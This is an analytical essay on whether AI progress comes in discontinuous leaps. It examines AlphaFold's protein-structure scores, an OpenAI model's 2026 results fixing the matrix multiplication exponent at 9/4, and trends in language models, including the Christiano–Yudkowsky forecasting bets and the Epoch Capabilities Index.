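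AlphaFold also predicted distances, and DeepMind seems to have had the idea independently. For each pair of amino acids, AlphaFold estimated the probability of each possible distance between them. It combined these estimates into an energy function that gives likely shapes low energy, then adjusted the chain step by step to lower the energy. DeepMind had started with more elaborate folding methods and discovered halfway through the contest that this simple one worked as well.

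In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard researcher who had entered the contest himself, found that AlphaFold had made about 1.8 contests' worth of progress in a single contest, measured against the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, had made almost exactly one. He also noted that the best score had risen about as much between 2014 and 2016, and that hardly anyone outside the field had noticed that earlier rise.

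AlQuraishi suspected that without AlphaFold, academics would have combined Xu's distances with Zhang's stronger folding software, and that a similar advance might have come in 2020. He also extended the trend, including AlphaFold's result, and found that the average score on the hardest targets would reach about 85 in two more contests, or four years. One could then call the problem solved as far as the overall fold was concerned. But he saw no real reason to expect the trend to last that long without new ideas.

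### What AlphaFold 2 changed

In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the hardest. AlQuraishi had heard beforehand that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, and guessed that this meant a median of about 80. He wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid." By his count, AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. On some targets it scored almost 90 when the next best method scored 20, which is no better than chance.

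Most of the components of AlphaFold 2 already existed. Researchers had co-evolution data and methods for predicting contacts and distances. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of shapes found by experiment, had been growing for decades and gave neural networks examples to learn from. *Attention*, a technique that lets a network work out which parts of its input matter for each part of its output, had transformed machine translation after 2017. Nevertheless, DeepMind's paper, reprinted in HackerNoon's *AI can now predict protein shapes with near perfect accuracy*, described AlphaFold 2 as "a completely different model" from its predecessor.

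One change in AlphaFold 2 was that its network processed the related sequences directly. Earlier methods gave the network only a table of how strongly each pair of positions varied together. AlphaFold 2 used attention to identify the informative sequences, roughly estimated the distances between positions, and used those estimates to reprocess the sequences, repeating this many times. It could therefore ignore sequences that did not belong and detect patterns involving more than two positions. It also worked well for proteins with few known relatives, on which most earlier methods had failed.

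The other main change was to train the whole program, from sequences to finished shape, as one system. In the 2018 version, a network predicted distances and a separate procedure turned them into a shape, so the network learned only to get the distances right. Some sets of predicted distances fit no possible three-dimensional object. AlphaFold 2 learned directly from errors in the final shape. AlQuraishi and another group had each built programs that worked this way before 2020, but these programs used much less evolutionary information and neither was competitive.

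The data still matter a great deal. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested general-purpose AI coding agents on the same problem. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without them.

### How far ahead of trend

The answer depends on whether the earlier trend includes AlphaFold's own result from 2018. If it does, the best average on the hardest targets had just risen by 12.8 points in two years, or 6.4 a year:

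(87.0 − 65.7) ÷ 6.4 − 2 = 1.3 years ahead

If it does not, the trend has to come from earlier contests, for which CASP's summary gives no averages. AlQuraishi's estimate can fill the gap. If 12.8 points were 1.8 contests' worth of progress, a normal contest brought about 7.1 points, or 3.56 a year. Starting from 2016, the sum is then:

(87.0 − 52.9) ÷ 3.56 − 4 = 5.6 years ahead

AlphaFold 2's lead is bigger when measured against a longer trend. If the 1996 score is counted as 20, the best score rose by only 1.6 points a year over the next two decades, and AlphaFold 2 was 17 years ahead of that pace.

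A straight line is also an odd choice for a score capped at 100, because the last points are usually the hardest to gain. One alternative is to assume that the gap between the score and 100 shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. The gap shrank by 27% between 2016 and 2018 and by 62% between 2018 and 2020.

| Earlier trend | Years ahead, straight line | Years ahead, shrinking gap |
|---|---|---|
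| 2016 to 2018, with AlphaFold | 1.3 | 4 |
| 2012 to 2016, at AlQuraishi's pace | 5.6 | 16 |
| 1996 to 2016 | 17 | 45 |

AlphaFold 2 was somewhere between 1 and 45 years ahead of trend. Whether it passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity depends on the row and column used, so the break is not robust by that group's standards. AI Impacts usually raises the expected pace after two fast rises in a row, and the rises to 2016 and to 2018 were about equally large, so it would probably use the first row.

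The first row shows how much warning people had, since the 2018 result was public and AlQuraishi's forecast from that year was off by only two years. But it is a poor test of whether DeepMind broke the trend, because it compares DeepMind's second advance with its first. The second row is a better test, and by that measure AlphaFold 2 made three contests' worth of progress in one.

AlQuraishi's expectations were further off on fine detail. He recalled in 2020 that he had not expected most predictions to score above 90 until the late 2020s. That would make AlphaFold 2 about eight years early by a specialist's estimate, although he had not written the forecast down beforehand.

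### One measurement every two years

A lead of 1.3 years is shorter than the gap between contests, so a small change in timing could have erased it. If DeepMind had needed another six months, it would have missed the 2020 contest, and its score of 87.0 would have appeared in 2022, eight months behind the same straight-line trend. If the program had been ready in 2019, its result would have appeared a year late, and its lead would have been understated.

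Infrequent contests also make progress look more abrupt. If CASP had run every month, and the best program had improved evenly from 65.7 in 2018 to 87.0 in 2020, it would have gained about 0.9 points a month. At AlQuraishi's earlier pace, 0.9 points was three months' progress, so each monthly record would have put the program another two months ahead of trend. Nobody would have called any of those 24 records a leap, but together they would have put the program four years ahead. AlphaFold was already 1.6 years ahead in 2018, which brings the total to the 5.6 years in the table.

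The two-year interval therefore doesn't change how far ahead AlphaFold 2 was in 2020, but it means the public record can't show whether the program got there in one large step or many small ones. CAMEO tests automatic prediction servers every week against newly released structures, but DeepMind was not running AlphaFold as a public server, so outsiders had no news of its progress for two years.

### How soon the others caught up

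The rest of the field kept improving at roughly the old rate. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best automatic servers of 2020, some of them open to anyone, did about as well as the best entries of any kind in 2018. Other teams had therefore caught up with the first AlphaFold within two years. AlQuraishi observed that the runner-up in 2020 was about where he had expected the leaders to be in 2022, so the field was slightly ahead of his forecast even without DeepMind.

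This makes the 2020 result a leap by one team, but other groups soon narrowed the gap. In July 2021, less than eight months after the contest, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Baker's group had worked from the outline of the method that DeepMind presented at the contest, in a talk that AlQuraishi complained had almost no detail. DeepMind released its full method and code the same month. By the 2022 contest no group stood out, and *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) found that most of the top groups were using AlphaFold 2 in some form.

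Christiano can't attribute AlphaFold's jump to neglect of the field as easily as he can AlphaGo's, since 97 research groups from 19 countries entered in 2020, though few of them could match DeepMind's budget. The speed at which others caught up fits his view better. A rival with an outline of the idea came close within months, so DeepMind's lead over other groups was short, although its lead over the old trend was not. The lead over other groups matters more to a forecaster worried about one developer pulling away from the rest.

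### What the scores have led to

Scores for single proteins have barely changed since 2020 because little room for improvement remains. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report almost no improvement between 2022 and 2024 and think that most predictions are now as close to the experimental structures as experimental error allows. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that for every target in 2024, at least one entrant predicted the correct fold.

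Complexes, which are groups of proteins that bind together, are harder to predict than single proteins. The main score for complexes almost doubled between 2020 and 2022, when entrants applied AlphaFold's methods to them, and then rose only a little. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* rated more than 30% of the 2024 targets highly challenging, particularly antibodies bound to their antigens, and each team predicted only about a quarter of the highly challenging targets correctly.

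In 2024, neural networks were no better than older methods at predicting the structure of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, and both did badly without a similar known structure to copy. The most likely reason is that scientists have found the structures of far fewer RNA molecules than proteins. This leaves much less data to train on, whereas AlphaFold 2 could draw on decades of protein experiments.

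The organisers described the 2024 results as a possible plateau (CASP, 2026) and designed the 2026 round around the weak areas. Its conference opened in Rome on 30 November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the best answer. The report gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so we can't tell from it whether the plateau has ended.

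During the 2020 contest itself, experimenters used AlphaFold 2's predictions to work out four structures that they had been unable to solve. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that a public database has since gained almost two million predicted complexes.

New medicines have come much more slowly. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's parent company Alphabet set up to turn this work into drugs, raised $5 billion in November 2026. In its announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) still described its first programmes as on their way to clinical trials, six years after AlphaFold 2's result. Its software has kept improving. In February the company reported more than twice the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, on a difficult test of predicting how small molecules fit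 into proteins.

Part of the delay is that drug designers need to know more than a protein's shape. The 2024 contest also asked entrants to rank molecules by how strongly they bind to a protein. The rankings agreed poorly with experiment, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. They did not improve when the organisers gave entrants the true structures and let them try again. Even a perfect AlphaFold would not have solved that problem, and drugs must still go through animal tests and human trials, which take years whatever software a company uses.

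## The matrix multiplication exponent

AlphaFold's scores levelled off because little room for improvement was left. In autumn 2026 the record for the matrix multiplication exponent also reached its limit, but in a single jump. The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows as the grids get larger. The record had fallen by only 0.0043 in 36 years when OpenAI released a method, found by one of its AI models, that lowered it by another 0.12. Seven weeks later the company released a proof that no method can lower it further.

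### What the exponent measures

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns gives a third of the same size. The school method computes each of the n² entries in the result by adding n products, so it needs n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though with more additions.

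The same trick works when each entry is a block of numbers, so a computer can cut a large matrix into four blocks, cut each block into four, and so on. Every time n doubles, the number of multiplications grows sevenfold instead of eightfold, so the total is n to the power log₂ 7, or about n^2.807. For matrices with 1,024 rows, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives 1,073,741,824 multiplications by the school method and 282,475,249 by Strassen's.

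The exponent, written ω (omega), is the lowest power of n that algorithms for multiplying two n × n matrices can get arbitrarily close to. Each new algorithm gives an upper bound on ω, so the record can only fall. The exponent is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries and an algorithm must write them all down. Many researchers hoped to reach 2, which Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) called "exponent two".

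*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the main records by year of publication, though some results appeared earlier as preprints. The table gives a selection of these records and adds OpenAI's result.

| Year | Who | Exponent | Fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | School method | 3 | – |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 | 0.193 |
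| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.7799 | 0.027 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 0.258 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 | 0.043 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | 0.104 |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams and colleagues | 2.3716 | 0.004 |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind and university researchers | 2.3712 | 0.0004 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 0.121 |

The exponent fell a hundred times as far between 1969 and 1990 as it did in the next 36 years.

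### The October method

OpenAI's proof starts from polynomials, such as 3 + 2z + 5z², which a computer can store as lists of coefficients. Multiplying polynomials takes little computation. The simplest case, a single number times a list of coefficients, is also the simplest matrix multiplication, a number times a row of numbers. A way to get many polynomial products from fewer multiplications can therefore lead to a way of multiplying matrices.

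Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, explains the key step. It is a way to multiply one polynomial, A, by each of c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on, using c multiplications instead of the obvious c + 1. The method multiplies A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, shifts each result one place further than the last, and adds them up. The middle terms cancel, leaving only A times P₁ at one end and A times the last polynomial at the other. If c is large enough, these do not overlap, so one can read off the first product and use it to recover the rest.

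This gives c + 1 products from c multiplications, but it saves nothing yet, because each difference is one coefficient longer than the polynomials it replaces. But the cancellation leaves empty positions between the two ends, and the method uses them to carry part of one more product. It adds to each difference one coefficient of a further polynomial, multiplied by a tiny quantity that a standard technique removes at the end. Now c multiplications give c + 2 outputs, though one of them is only part of a product, and the differences have not become longer.

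Repeating the step in many variables multiplies the gain. After converting the result to matrices, Pass can get as close as he likes to the exponent

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 the exponent is 2.367, which is below the record of August 2026, and with c = 100 it is 2.261. For very large c the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so their ratio approaches 3/2 and the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

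OpenAI's 13-page argument proves that such algorithms exist but does not construct one, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of the October release. Outside mathematicians soon found other proofs. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended the result from the complex numbers to every field, meaning any number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They also showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients could get below 9/4. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) gave another proof in November, in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*.

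### Sixteen years or a thousand

The last record before OpenAI's was 2.371177, set two months earlier, so the new method lowered the exponent by 0.1212. Between 1990 and 2026 the record fell by an average of 0.00012 a year, and at that rate the step would have taken about 1,000 years. If the trend starts in 1969 instead, the average fall was 0.0077 a year, and the step would have taken only 16 years. Ending the trends in 2024 changes these estimates to about 1,050 and 13 years, so the start date matters much more than the end date.

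The trend could also be a steadily shrinking gap, as with AlphaFold's scores. Here it would be the gap between the exponent and 2, which was the lowest conceivable exponent before November 2026.

| Trend drawn from | Years ahead, straight line | Years ahead, shrinking gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 to 2026 | 16 | 29 |
| 1990 to 2026 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 2021 to 2026 | 360 | 440 |

The 1990 baseline is easier to defend. The record fell by about 0.02 a year before 1990 and by about 0.0001 a year afterwards, so the long-run average of 0.0077 describes neither period. Anyone making a forecast in September 2026 would have used the recent pace. Extending the fast early trend from 1990 would have predicted 9/4 in 1996 and 2 in 2008, which is impossible. In all three rows, the jump exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity, and with either of the later starting dates it is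 a large one.

The 1,000-year figure still needs care, because the slow pace came largely from one ageing method. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, the paper behind the August record, note that every improvement of the past 40 years relied on the *laser method*. It starts from a formula that computes several overlapping products efficiently, combines many copies of it, and discards terms until separate matrix products remain. In 2021 Quanta Magazine already described the newest record at the time as the end of the line for this approach. Under Alexander's rule that a trend should last about as long again as it already has, the slow period would have continued for perhaps another 36 years, not 1,000.

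The exponent had also jumped before. Schönhage's step in 1981 was more than twice as large as OpenAI's and about 92 years ahead of the trend since Strassen's first algorithm. Coppersmith and Winograd's step was nearly as large as OpenAI's. A forecaster looking at the whole history could have expected another big step whenever somebody found a new method. But 36 years had passed without a big step, and nothing in the record showed that one was close.

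The mathematician Steven Strogatz, whom thezvi quotes in *New Math from OpenAI*, compared the result to Bob Beamon's long jump at the 1968 Olympics, which beat the world record by 55 centimetres. Beamon's record stood for 23 years, but nobody will ever beat 9/4.

### Why the curve ends

On 24 November OpenAI released *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, a 111-page proof that ω is exactly 9/4. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* outlines the argument, which concerns the seemingly unrelated task of checking whether a list contains any item twice. A network of simple components can do this by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. If ω were below 9/4, one could compress many such networks into one, and repeating the compression would produce a network smaller than any that can do the job. This is a contradiction,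 so ω cannot be below 9/4. OpenAI also wrote out the result in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof.

The proof rules out the exponent of 2 that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had claimed in September. Scott Aaronson, who studies computational complexity, was less surprised by the value 2.25 than by a proof that ω is greater than 2 at all. Nobody had raised the lower limit above 2 in the 57 years since Strassen's algorithm. AI Impacts' formula therefore gives no value for this jump.

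Part of the argument is a major result in its own right. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed it while reading the paper. The proof implies that a circuit checking a list for repeats must use more logic gates per item as the list gets longer. Researchers had been trying to prove anything of this kind for general circuits and comparable problems since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not presented the result as a separate discovery, and anyone following only the exponent would have missed it.

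Now that ω is known, there can be no new records. After the *Great Eastern*, later ships showed how long the rest of the industry took to catch up, but no later exponent can show whether the old pace of progress would have resumed. The proof also shows that the record of August 2026 had covered 84% of the distance from the school method's exponent of 3 to the true value of 9/4, not the 63% it seemed to have covered when the target was 2. OpenAI's method covered the rest.

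### Why computers are no faster

The exponent describes only how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly a constant times n to that power, and the constant can be enormous. For matrices with 1,024 rows, a method with exponent 9/4 would need about 48 times fewer multiplications than Strassen's if the constants were equal, but it would need more if its constant were over 48 times as large. With a constant a billion times as large as Strassen's, it would need fewer multiplications only for matrices with more than about 10¹⁶ rows. Such a matrix has 10³² entries, far more than all the world's computers could store.

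Nobody has given a practical matrix size at which the new method is faster. Pass calls his version "galactic", a term for algorithms that are faster only on impractically large inputs, and the earlier record-setting algorithms were galactic too. Quanta Magazine wrote in 2022 that those earlier algorithms were of purely theoretical interest. Reports of the November proof, such as NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years*, also told readers not to expect faster chatbots.

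Progress on matrices of the sizes people use is separate from progress on the exponent. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves algorithms, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method, applied twice, takes 49. Applying the new method repeatedly to larger blocks gives an exponent of only 2.79, which would have been a record in 1978 but not in 1979. The November proof leaves plenty of room for practical gains of this sort, since it shows that matrices with 1,024 rows need at least about 3 million multiplications or divisions, while Strassen's method uses 282 million.

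The October proof used tools that Strassen and others had developed in the 1980s, but its central step was new, and so far it has changed only theory. Bitcoin is nearly the reverse case, since it combined old parts and eventually had a large effect on the world. Like most of the leaps AI Impacts found, the proof's leap is in a feature, not in overall value.

### A leap in a field that people had not neglected

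This was a busy field with slow, steady progress, where Christiano would not expect a giant jump. Dupont and colleagues call finding the exponent a major open question in theoretical computer science. Their team of ten included Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who had held several of the previous records. They used machine-learning techniques to adjust about 7 million parameters of the laser method, up from about 25,000, and then had AlphaEvolve improve the procedure. Together, these steps lowered the upper bound on the exponent by 0.00016. Zadeh lowered it by a further 0.00002 in a paper dated 6 October, the day OpenAI released its method.

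A defender of Christiano could reply that there was little money in the field, though it had prestige, because nobody can use the algorithms. That is true, and it makes the case weaker evidence about technologies with large markets. They could also say that many researchers worked on the laser method while the polynomial approach was neglected. But the same kind of reply makes his explanation of AlphaGo hard to test.

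A surge of spending on this problem does not explain the jump either. By thezvi's account, OpenAI gave an unreleased general-purpose model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model used about three hours of computing per solution on average. The release contained 372 groups of results, or roughly one for every eleven problems. The lower bound took longer. According to the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, the model had been working on it since the October release.

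An OpenAI model was now doing the work. Unlike AlphaGo, it was general-purpose, and whatever it cost to develop, it could try thousands of problems at little extra cost. The leap would look even more abrupt on a graph of the exponent against the effort spent on matrix multiplication than on a graph against time.

The model came from one of the most crowded and best-funded fields, which is where Christiano expects powerful AI to come from. The case is therefore evidence against his view that progress on a single well-studied problem stays smooth, but not against his view of where the decisive system will come from. Earlier records of the exponent gave almost no warning of the October 2026 result. To anticipate it, a forecaster would have had to watch what AI models could do across mathematics.

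## Language models since GPT-3

The AI that found the new matrix method belongs to a line of systems that began with *language models*, neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. Forecasters of AGI now argue mainly about these systems. They agree that the systems have improved quickly since 2020, but quick improvement does not count as a jump if it follows the existing trend.

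### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion *parameters*, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, and GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 117 times as many. GPT-3 could often do a new task when given a few examples in its instructions, which GPT-2 could rarely do. In the September 2021 transcript of his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky grouped GPT-3 with AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as results that caught gradualists unprepared.

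GPT-3's size should be compared with that of the 17-billion-parameter model Microsoft announced in February 2020, not with GPT-2's. The record for model size had risen elevenfold in the year before that announcement. At that pace, the tenfold rise to GPT-3 would have taken about eleven and a half months. It took three and a half, so GPT-3 was eight months ahead of the trend.

Parameters are an input, though, and matter only for the performance they produce. Yudkowsky thought that the usual measure of output, the fall in a model's prediction errors, was also a poor guide to how far ahead GPT-3 was. In the November transcript by Christiano and Yudkowsky, he preferred to ask, as he had for EfficientZero, how much more data or computing power the older system would need to catch up. OpenAI's tests give a partial answer. The company trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million parameters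 upwards, and the errors fell steadily as the models grew. The design was also nearly the same as GPT-2's, so most of GPT-3's advantage came from spending more on the same method.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Scores on particular tasks rose much less steadily. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time, and harder sums less than 10% of the time. The full version got every two-digit addition right and 80% of the three-digit ones.

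In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected dozens of such cases and called them *emergent abilities*. They defined an emergent ability as one that small models lack and larger models have, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. Such abilities would support Gwern's objection that a smooth curve of prediction errors does not show which abilities come next.

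Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued in 2023 that the scoring creates most of these jumps. In a large collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, the jumps became gradual improvement.

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a mistake at any step ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p²⁰. Now let p rise by exactly five percentage points a year:

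| Year | Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 85% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 90% | 12% |
| 5 | 95% | 36% |

The underlying skill improved at the same rate throughout, but somebody who ran the task a hundred times a year would probably see no successes in years 0 and 1, and 36 in year 5. The year 5 result is almost seven years ahead of a straight-line trend through years 0 to 4, but a few weeks behind an exponential one.

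Scoring does not explain every sudden jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found some tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their prediction errors fell below a certain level, even when the score gave partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring is also often right for somebody who pays for finished work, because an accountant whose software gets 19 steps out of 20 right still has a wrong set of accounts. The jump in usefulness in this example is real, but a forecaster who tracked accuracy on each step would have expected it.

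Yudkowsky worries about steps that nobody is tracking. In the November transcript, he agreed that a fourfold gain in efficiency over two years is ordinary software progress, and said that a tenfold gain could drive the kind of abrupt change he expects. But he thought the more likely danger was an innovation that takes some part of the problem from impossible to possible but expensive. In his hypothetical example, a laboratory publishes a method that looks like a 20% improvement but turns out to be the missing piece of a different project.

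### The Olympiad bet

One recorded forecast in this field is Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school pupils. Christiano published the terms in early 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could earn a gold medal under the usual time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later took as exactly 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. He thought a bronze or silver was much more likely, perhaps 20%, and said that neither would earn Yudkowsky any credit.

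They measured the credit in bits, using the ratio between the two men's probabilities for what actually happened:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92 ÷ 84) = 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit.

If an observer thinks the bet is a fair test of the winner's view, one bit should double the odds they give it. Christiano at first said that a gold medal should give Yudkowsky twice his own weight as a forecaster. After a commenter objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question, Christiano moved this to a footnote and added that people could reasonably change their minds very little.

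He also wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability estimate for a sudden AI transition from 30% to perhaps 50%, and for transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. But he did not think the bet tested his main argument, because few people had invested in theorem proving, it mattered little to the economy, and there was almost no earlier trend to extend.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of gold, though some solutions took far longer than the contest allows. In July 2025 experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed the result when a prediction market on the question paid out. When that market opened in 2022, traders put the chance at 40% to 58%, far above either man's figure.

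Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, argues in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medals were a weak test of new ability. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The models solved five problems, rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and missed the sixth, rated 50. Another Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and Google's 2024 system had solved one rated 40. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, the range that could have revealed a new ability. Only one other contest since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or lower.

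Epoch AI does say that the models became more reliable. The models had one attempt at each problem and wrote five proofs in ordinary language with no logical gaps. Reliability matters a lot in long tasks, as the 20-step example shows, but it can improve gradually.

Christiano said in 2022 that one of the four contests would probably be fairly easy, and that this accounted for most of his 8%. An easy contest therefore does not excuse his forecast, which already allowed for one. Yudkowsky earned his bit because progress was faster than Christiano expected, but a near miss in 2024 followed by a narrow gold in 2025 does not look like a leap. By then the argument had become hard to follow. After the market paid out, one commenter wrote that he had lost track of which views the bet was supposed to distinguish between.

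### What coding assistants earn

Christiano made another checkable forecast in September 2021, just after OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes computer code. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly and at a surprisingly high level. Christiano called it a far better demonstration than anything before it, but still not useful. In the transcript of their discussion, he guessed that its value would climb quickly to something under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky thought he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and spread to lots of programmers. He offered to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's path, but they could not agree on a measure.

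Christiano's path was much too low. GitHub began charging for Copilot, an assistant built on Codex, in June 2022. If revenue had been the full $10 million a year then and had doubled annually, it would have reached about $105 million by November 2025 and $125 million by February 2026. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that Claude Code, its own coding assistant, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. By February 2026 the rate was $2.5 billion. This one product was earning about ten times the revenue on Christiano's path in November and twenty times in February. On his path, revenue would not have reached $1 billion until early 2029.

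It is harder to say whether revenue jumped. Going from $10 million to $1 billion in about three and a half years means doubling every six months, and Claude Code's revenue then more than doubled in three months. But a single product can also grow quickly by taking customers from others. Cursor, a rival assistant, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year in the same month as Claude Code, but adding the two figures would count some revenue twice, because Cursor pays Anthropic and other companies for the models it uses. A proper test would need the monthly total for all assistants, without this double counting.

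Christiano and Yudkowsky had both warned that revenue is an imperfect measure. Christiano thought that programmers might adopt a new tool slowly, which would smooth the revenue curve even if the tool improved in jumps. Yudkowsky pointed out that competition can keep a company's earnings far below the value its product creates. The known figures fit exponential growth from a small start, as Christiano expected, but the growth was much steeper than he predicted. Yudkowsky's forecast was so broad that almost any revenue would have fit it.

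### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single contest or product may not represent overall progress, so forecasters also want a measure that combines many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best models without this feature had been gaining about 6 points a year.

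The thirteen models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 all scored within 2.2 points of the newer line, which is about two months of progress. They are this close partly because Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, and the previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes 4.3 months. GPT-6 Astra was not yet in Epoch AI's data on 1 September, so it probably came out at most ten weeks before Fable 5.2. Subtracting the time between the two releases leaves Fable 5.2 two to four months ahead of that pace.

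The trend line gives a slightly larger figure. It was at about 168 on the day of the release, so Fable 5.2 was six points, or five months, ahead. Epoch AI's method also gives a range that should contain nine out of ten new records. The top of that range was 174 that week, about the same as Fable 5.2's score, and only about one new record in twenty should score that high. The result was unusually good, but AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity is ten years of progress, which on this index would take a jump of 140 points.

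Anthropic's lead was also short, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2 by 17 November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A high score on the index is therefore a proxy for useful work, and usefulness may rise earlier, later or less evenly than the score.

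### Why single tests leap while the index does not

Scores on individual tests jump far more than the index does. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026, about half a year after Opus 4.5 came out. This comparison overstates the field's progress, because Opus 4.5 was about four points below the index's trend at release, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached about 75% in between.

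Fable 5.2's gains over its predecessor were just as uneven. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model's score rose from 56.3% to 69.9% on a coding test, but from 27.6% to 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, where the best rival scored 29.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still beat Fable 5.2 on a test of office work.

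The mathematics behind such indexes explains part of the difference. For a similar index made up only of maths tests, Epoch AI assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, the chance is 5% when ability is three units below the difficulty, 50% when they are equal, and 95% when ability is three units above. If a is 3, the same climb from 5% to 95% takes only two units of ability instead of six. A test full of similar, sharply separating questions will therefore stay near zero for years and then fill up quickly, even while θ rises in a straight line.

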